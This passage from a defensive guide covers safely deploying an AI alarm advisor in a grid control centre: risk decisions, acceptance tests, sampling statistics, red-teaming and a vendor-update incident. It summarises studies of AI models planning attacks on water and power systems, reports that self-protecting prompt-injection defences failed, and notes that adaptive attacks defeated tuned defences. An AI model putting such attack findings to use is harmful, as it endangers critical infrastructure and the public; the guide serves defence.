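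The models mostly used default passwords and the devices' own protocols, so they saved the attacker time without needing new kinds of attack. They also found a SCADA gateway with open, authenticated connections to 14 devices. From there, an attacker could send commands and falsify the operators' screens at the same time. Firewalls and network separation slowed the models, but they often found another route. People had to approve any action with a physical effect. InfoCom's *Η Booz Allen προειδοποιεί για ταχύτατες επιθέσεις AI σε βιομηχανικά συστήματα* (2026) describes the findings as preliminary.

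Evidence from real attacks is more limited. Help Net Security describes a Dragos report of an attacker who used commercial AI, mostly Claude, to map the networks of several Mexican government organisations. The AI identified a water-system management interface as a possible route to OT, but Dragos found no evidence that the attacker reached the control systems.

AI also makes stolen grid data more useful. Yeni Şafak's *Study finds AI models plot infrastructure attacks in 90% of attempts* describes tests by the security company Frenos, in which three commercial models produced workable plans for attacks on water and power systems about 90% of the time. The best open-weight model did so 36.2% of the time. Frenos stressed that the models worked from information it supplied, and that the tests didn't show the models could carry out an attack. An intruder who copied the advisor's grid model would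 have the kind of information Frenos supplied.

Suppliers' safeguards may not limit attackers for long, because anyone can run an open-weight model privately. Haigh expects open models with cyber abilities comparable to Astra's during 2027. But defenders can use these abilities too. AISI had models examine its own live systems, and they found previously unknown critical flaws, including weaknesses in the supply chain. The invented centre could have models examine the advisor's software before buying it.

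Better attackers don't necessarily change the share of the original risk that the advisor must prevent to break even. If AI doubled both the original risk and the chance of a takeover, the total risk would be 2% without the advisor and 2.5% with it. The gap would double, but the break-even share would still be 25%.

Attacks on the advisor's ordinary servers may become easier at a faster rate than attacks on the control system. If the chance of an advisor takeover tripled to 15% while the original risk rose only to 1.5%, the advisor would have to prevent 50% of the original risk to avoid raising overall risk. A two-way link would make this worse, because a more skilled intruder is also more likely to get through it.

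### Accept, restrict, move offline or reject

The manager who signs the risk comparison under the tenth requirement should first check whether there is any reason to reject the advisor, because no benefit to operators outweighs an open command path. If there is none, the manager then considers how much the advisor may do.

| Decision | When it applies | What the advisor may do |
|---|---|---|
| Reject | It has a command path nobody can close, it makes an intolerable event possible, the supplier refuses essential checks, or a simpler tool does the job | Nothing |
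| Move offline | It is useful for planning or training, but the utility can't make the live data link safe or the risk of live use is too high | Work on copied data, with no live feed and no switching advice |
| Restrict | The design is sound, but nobody has shown that switching advice prevents enough harm to offset its risk | Explain live alarms without recommending actions |
| Accept | The measured benefit exceeds the added risk even under pessimistic assumptions | Give switching advice within the ten requirements |

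Moving the advisor offline or restricting it changes the proposal, so the manager has to compare the new version with the control room as well. An offline advisor can still leak the grid model or put a wrong step into a switching order.

The invented centre should restrict its advisor to explaining alarms for now. Advice on switching would have to prevent 25% of the original risk, and nobody has measured whether it prevents any. If the advisor only explains alarms, perhaps 1% of takeovers would lead to harm, mostly through hidden alarms. It would then need to prevent only 5% of the original risk, which seems achievable but still needs testing.

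To justify letting the advisor give advice on switching, the centre could stage cyberattacks in its simulator with and without the advisor. Suppose operators fail to prevent harm in 20 of 40 sessions without it and 12 of 40 with it. Failures would be 40% lower with the advisor, but a difference of this size could still be due to chance, so the centre would need to run more sessions before accepting the advisor.

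The decision also needs an expiry date. Haigh advises organisations to treat any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date, and Cooling Tower went from unsolved to solved between AISI's April and May reports. Six months would be a reasonable limit for the invented centre, with the advisor losing its live feed if nobody has renewed the decision by then.

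## Testing the installation and keeping it within its limits

The manager's risk decision assumes that the gateway, the accounts and the software limits work as designed. Acceptance tests check this on the installed equipment. The first tests should confirm that nothing on the advisor's side can reach the control network, because later tests deliberately give the model hostile material.

### Five acceptance tests

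Someone other than the supplier should run the tests. The inspector first follows every cable from the advisor's server, the operator's second screen and the receiving proxy, and checks it against the network drawing. The inspector then unplugs the gateway's optical fibre and holds a light meter to the receiving side, which should emit no light. While the fibre is unplugged, the advisor's data should stop changing. If the data keeps updating, the advisor has another feed that is missing from the drawing.

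Next, a tester tries to send harmless commands on a test system, where a lamp replaces the breaker and the gateway has the same settings as the real one. The tester first sends an "open" command from inside the test control network, and the lamp must light to show that the setup works. The tester then sends the same command from the advisor's side with administrator rights, and the lamp must stay dark. On the live installation, the tester only tries to open connections, as the first requirement specifies. With 70 addresses, 65,535 ports and two protocols (TCP and UDP), that makes 9.2 million attempts, or about two and a half hours at 1,000 a second. Operators need a warning, because that much traffic could disturb an old controller if a route exists.

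In the third test, the inspector searches for accounts and software that could issue a command. The inspector collects every password, key and certificate on the advisor's server and tries each one from a computer inside the control network, because every login from the advisor's side would fail whether or not the password was valid. The inspector also checks that the broker offers only the seven approved functions. If the inspector finds a code library that can send IEC 61850 commands, the supplier should remove it, because the advisor has no use for it.

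In the fourth test, the advisor receives false measurements and hostile documents on the test system. The supplier should see only some of the cases in advance. Each case needs several runs because, as CISA and its partners note, engineers usually build randomness into a language model's output. The testers should mix in genuine data, since an advisor that refused to answer anything would otherwise pass. They also need fresh cases for the final score. When Xia tuned several gates to reject 10% of safe requests, the gates rejected 15% to 18% of them on new cases. The invented centre's advisor only explains alarms for now, but the centre should also test switching advice, because it would need the results before allowing the advisor to give any.

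Finally, trainers disable the advisor during a simulator exercise without telling the operators when. They switch it off once and freeze its screen once. A frozen screen is harder to notice because the displayed age of the data freezes too.

The numerical limits in the table are examples.

| Test | Pass condition | Evidence to keep |
|---|---|---|
| Cabling and gateway direction | Every cable is on the drawing, the receiving side emits no light, and the data stop when the fibre is out | Photographs, serial numbers, meter readings and the signed drawing |
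| Harmless writes | The lamp lights only for the command from inside, and the control-side recorder detects nothing from the advisor's side | The list of attempts, and traffic recordings from both sides |
| Accounts and software | No credential works on a system that can issue commands, and the broker offers only the seven functions | Account lists, login results and fingerprints of all installed files |
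| False measurements and hostile documents | In every agreed case, the advisor withholds switching advice or names the doubtful reading, and it makes no unlisted tool call. It wrongly withholds advice in at most 5% of genuine cases | Every input and output, with the versions of the model, instructions and broker |
| Removal during an exercise | The advisor is off within one minute, operators notice a frozen screen within two, and they complete all their duties | The simulator log, the times and the operators' comments |

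### Inspection and sampling

One careful inspection can settle a claim about something that stays the same from one trial to the next, such as a cable, an account list or a list of functions, but only for the day of the inspection. The model's response to a false reading and the operator's response to bad advice vary between trials, so the utility has to estimate them from a sample of trials.

The broker's rules are ordinary code, which an inspector can read and then test with every kind of bad input. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) supports putting as much protection as possible into such code. The study tested nine defence set-ups against more than 20,000 attacks, which changed in response to earlier failures. Every set-up that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. A filter in the application's code, which checked each response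 before the user received it, leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks. The attackers were trying to extract secrets planted in the model's input, which are presumably much easier for a program to recognise than misleading advice.

For claims that need sampling, the utility can calculate what a clean result allows. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives an upper bound, at 95% confidence, of about 3/n:

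- 500 trials without a failure: 3 ÷ 500 = 0.6%
- 3,000 trials without a failure: 3 ÷ 3,000 = 0.1%

*Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, gives this rule for samples above 30 and warns that seeing no harmful events doesn't prove a treatment harmless. It says that how thoroughly the researchers looked for harm also matters. Testers who check only for wrong recommendations will miss any alarms the advisor leaves out of its summaries. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* recommends a formula that also works at other confidence levels. At 99% confidence, the 3 in the rule becomes 4.6, so the failure rate could still be as high as about 0.9% after 500 trials without a failure.

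The trials also have to be independent. The language models made 174 unsafe requests, none of which led to a violation, and Xia gives an upper bound of 2.1% on the violation rate. But the requests came from only 29 grid situations, with three models facing each situation under two attacks. If the six results for a situation tend to agree, the effective sample is closer to 29 and the bound closer to 10%. Similarly, if a utility runs 100 documents 30 times each, the bound for new documents may be nearer 3% than 0.1%, because the 3,000 runs cover only 100 documents.

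### Why a clean sample doesn't limit an attacker who adapts

The 3/n rule assumes that future cases will resemble the test cases, but an attacker chooses the cases. If one hostile wording in 100,000 defeats the advisor, 3,000 random trials would have a 97% chance of finding no failures. The utility would then report an upper bound of 0.1% on the failure rate, even though an attacker who found the wording could use it every time.

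Published defences show the same gap. In tests on a small model, *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) found that the defences that scored best against fixed attacks let through up to 50% of adapted ones. Nasr and colleagues recommend testing against attackers who know the defence and spend considerable resources to defeat it.

Weak test attacks can also make a defence look better than it is. In *AutoDojo* (2026), a fixed attack succeeded against Claude Haiku 4.5 only 0.3% of the time with no defence, so any defence added to that model would have seemed nearly perfect. The utility should therefore also run its hostile-document tests with the protections switched off. If hardly any of the attacks succeed, the documents are too weak to test the protections.

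Even when an adaptive attack fails, its failure may be poor evidence that the defence is robust. *RAISED* (2026), which presents a method for training models to resist injection, reports an automated search for attacks on its own defence. The search got no signal about which attempts came closer to success, so it couldn't improve them, and the paper does not count its failure as evidence of robustness.

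The invented centre should still hire a team to attack a copy of the advisor, giving the team the full design and perhaps ten working days. It should record what the team achieved under those conditions, without turning the result into a percentage. Xia's procedure is a good model for the final measurement because Xia fixed the gates' settings and the attack method before opening 300 fresh cases, so neither could be tailored to them. Whatever the team finds, the centre should assume that somebody will eventually fool the model, and accept the advisor only if the inspected barriers and the operators' checks would limit the damage.

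### Where to run the tests

CISA and its partners advise testing first on equipment built for that purpose, where set-ups are simple and tests can be repeated quickly, then on more realistic systems, including hardware-in-the-loop laboratories, and last in production. They also warn against exposing production data in test environments, so a utility should give any outside laboratory an invented grid model instead of its real one.

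An operator training simulator is a good place to run the shutdown exercise and the seeded-error tests because operators work with familiar displays. But it may not include the gateway or the real network, so it can't replace the tests of cabling and write access.

A hardware-in-the-loop laboratory suits the write test because it connects real controllers or relays to a simulated grid. In *GridStratLLM*, Kellerer and Hagenmeyer (2026) used one to record just over 24 hours of data containing 436 attacks, to help others train intrusion-detection software. A utility could test its traffic monitors on such recordings. These recordings cover the industrial protocols Modbus and S7, so a control centre whose substations use IEC 61850 would need others.

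Hidden-truth simulations, such as Xia's 123-bus study, suit the false-measurement test because testers can score each decision against the simulated grid's true state, which the advisor never sees. Xia's main set of 1,500 language-model runs cost only $61 in model fees. But the study used snapshots of a steady grid, without a simulated communication network or real hardware.

The U.S. Department of Energy has built two testbeds with Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory. The department's *CESER and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory Launch AI Testbed* (2026) describes one of them, Mjölnir, which opened in April 2026. CESER is the department's energy-cybersecurity office. Users upload a model and run attacks on it to estimate how likely it is to behave unsafely or reveal sensitive data, and how it performs after a failure or compromise. Utilities can use the results to compare candidate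 models.

Stormbreaker extends Mjölnir to language models and agents in power systems and OT. The U.S. Department of Energy's *CESER Releases New Testbed to Advance LLM and Agentic AI Evaluation* (2026), from July, describes two methods:

- Configuration transfer changes one or more parts of the set-up, such as the instructions, the tools or the environment, and measures the effect. A utility could use it to compare an advisor before and after an update.
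- Limit discovery makes a scenario harder until the model fails. A tester could, for example, falsify one more reading in each run.

These methods address a weakness of ordinary benchmarks, which change the model and keep everything else fixed. But the announcement reports no test results and doesn't describe the simulated grid, so a utility can't yet judge how well the results would apply to a control room. Utilities can ask the department for a demonstration. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Artificial Intelligence For Operationally Resilient Technologies and Systems* describes the wider programme, which includes the testbeds, defence against AI-enabled attacks and the use of AI by defenders. Even after an excellent Stormbreaker result, the utility would still have to inspect its own cables and accounts.

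### Logs, alerts and retesting

After acceptance, the broker should log each question, the measurements and passages the model received, every tool request, the answer, and the versions of the software involved. If operators ask 200 questions a day, each question uses all eight calls, and each call returns 500 readings of 16 bytes, the readings take up only 12.8 megabytes a day, so the centre has no reason to keep only a sample. The logs should be kept on a separate server where the advisor can add entries but can't change or delete them.

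The monitor on the control network watches for packets from the advisor's side. It won't detect an intruder who tries to send commands backwards through the gateway, because the commands never reach the control network. A second monitor on the advisor's network should therefore report any attempt to contact an unapproved address. Staff should replay a recorded test packet into both monitors every week, since they could mistake a broken monitor's lack of alerts for a lack of intruders.

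CISA and its partners recommend recording a "known good state" to which the utility can restore the system. For the advisor, this means the approved files, accounts, functions and settings. A program compares the live system with this record every night. The record must be kept outside the supplier's software, or an update could replace both the advisor and the record.

| Change | Tests to repeat |
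|---|---|
| New model, fine-tuning or standing instructions | False measurements and hostile documents |
| Supplier's software update | Accounts and software, harmless writes, and hostile documents |
| New cable, switch, router or firewall rule | Cabling, harmless writes and the trace of command paths |
| New program or person reading the advisor's output | The trace of command paths |
| New line, meter or line limit | False measurements for that part of the grid |
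| Six-monthly renewal of the risk decision | All five tests |

A model on the utility's own server doesn't change by itself, so its answers can become less accurate as the grid changes. The centre can detect some of these errors by asking the model the same 200 reference questions every month and comparing its answers with reference answers updated to match the current grid.

### When to switch the advisor off

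The invented centre can set strict limits because its operators have practised working without the advisor. It switches the advisor off completely in any of these cases:

- A packet from the advisor's network arrives in the control network.
- The advisor's server tries to contact an unapproved address.
- The nightly comparison finds an unapproved file, account or function.
- The software count shows that the advisor has left out an alarm without listing it.

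An attacker could trigger one of these on purpose during an emergency, but the centre would lose only the assistant's advice. If the centre later allows the assistant to advise on switching, the earlier rules on refused recommendations and seeded errors also apply.

After a shutdown, staff follow a written sequence:

1. The shift supervisor tells every operator that the advisor is off and that recent advice may be wrong.
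2. Security staff disconnect the advisor's server but leave it running, because switching it off would erase evidence in its memory.
3. They copy the logs and list all the advice since the last clean comparison.
4. Operators and planners recheck every decision that relied on this advice, starting with work that crews haven't finished.
5. If any traffic arrived in the control network, the utility treats the event as an intrusion there and investigates the SCADA servers and controllers too.
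6. Engineers restore the known good state, repair the cause and repeat the relevant tests before the manager allows the advisor back.

### A vendor update adds "create switching order"

On a Monday, the supplier of the invented centre's advisor releases an update that it describes as an urgent security fix with "workflow improvements". An engineer confirms that the file's fingerprint matches the supplier's. Because the security flaw is serious, the manager approves the update and lets staff postpone the repeat tests until the next day. They install the update at 3 p.m.

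On Tuesday, the nightly comparison finds that the advisor has eight functions instead of seven. The new one, create_switching_order, turns the advisor's suggestions into a switching order and saves it in a folder that planners can open. CISA and its partners warn that if suppliers aren't open about their products, utilities may not learn of functions that modify standard engineering workflows.

The traffic monitors have detected nothing, and the connection test would still pass, because the function never contacts the control network. But it is a command path, since a planner could issue the order and a field crew could carry it out. It also goes beyond what the manager approved, which was for the advisor only to explain alarms.

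The supervisor switches the advisor off at 2:01, and security staff disconnect its server and copy the logs. The model has called the function four times in 11 hours. Nobody opened three of the drafts, but a planner copied steps from the fourth into an order for Wednesday. The supervisor withdraws that order, and two planners write a new one without looking at the draft.

The engineers disable an account that the installer created with permission to write to the planners' folder, and restore the whole previous version from the known good copy. Deleting the function from the broker's list would be the quickest repair, but its code would stay on the server, where an intruder could run it, and the next update might put the function back on the list.

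That version still has the security flaw, so the advisor stays off while the supplier prepares an update with the fix but without the function. The update arrives nine days later. An engineer installs it on an isolated machine, searches for the function, the account and the folder, and finds none of them. The centre then repeats the three tests for a software update, and the manager signs the approval. From then on, the installation program compares the function lists itself and refuses any update that adds a function without separate approval.
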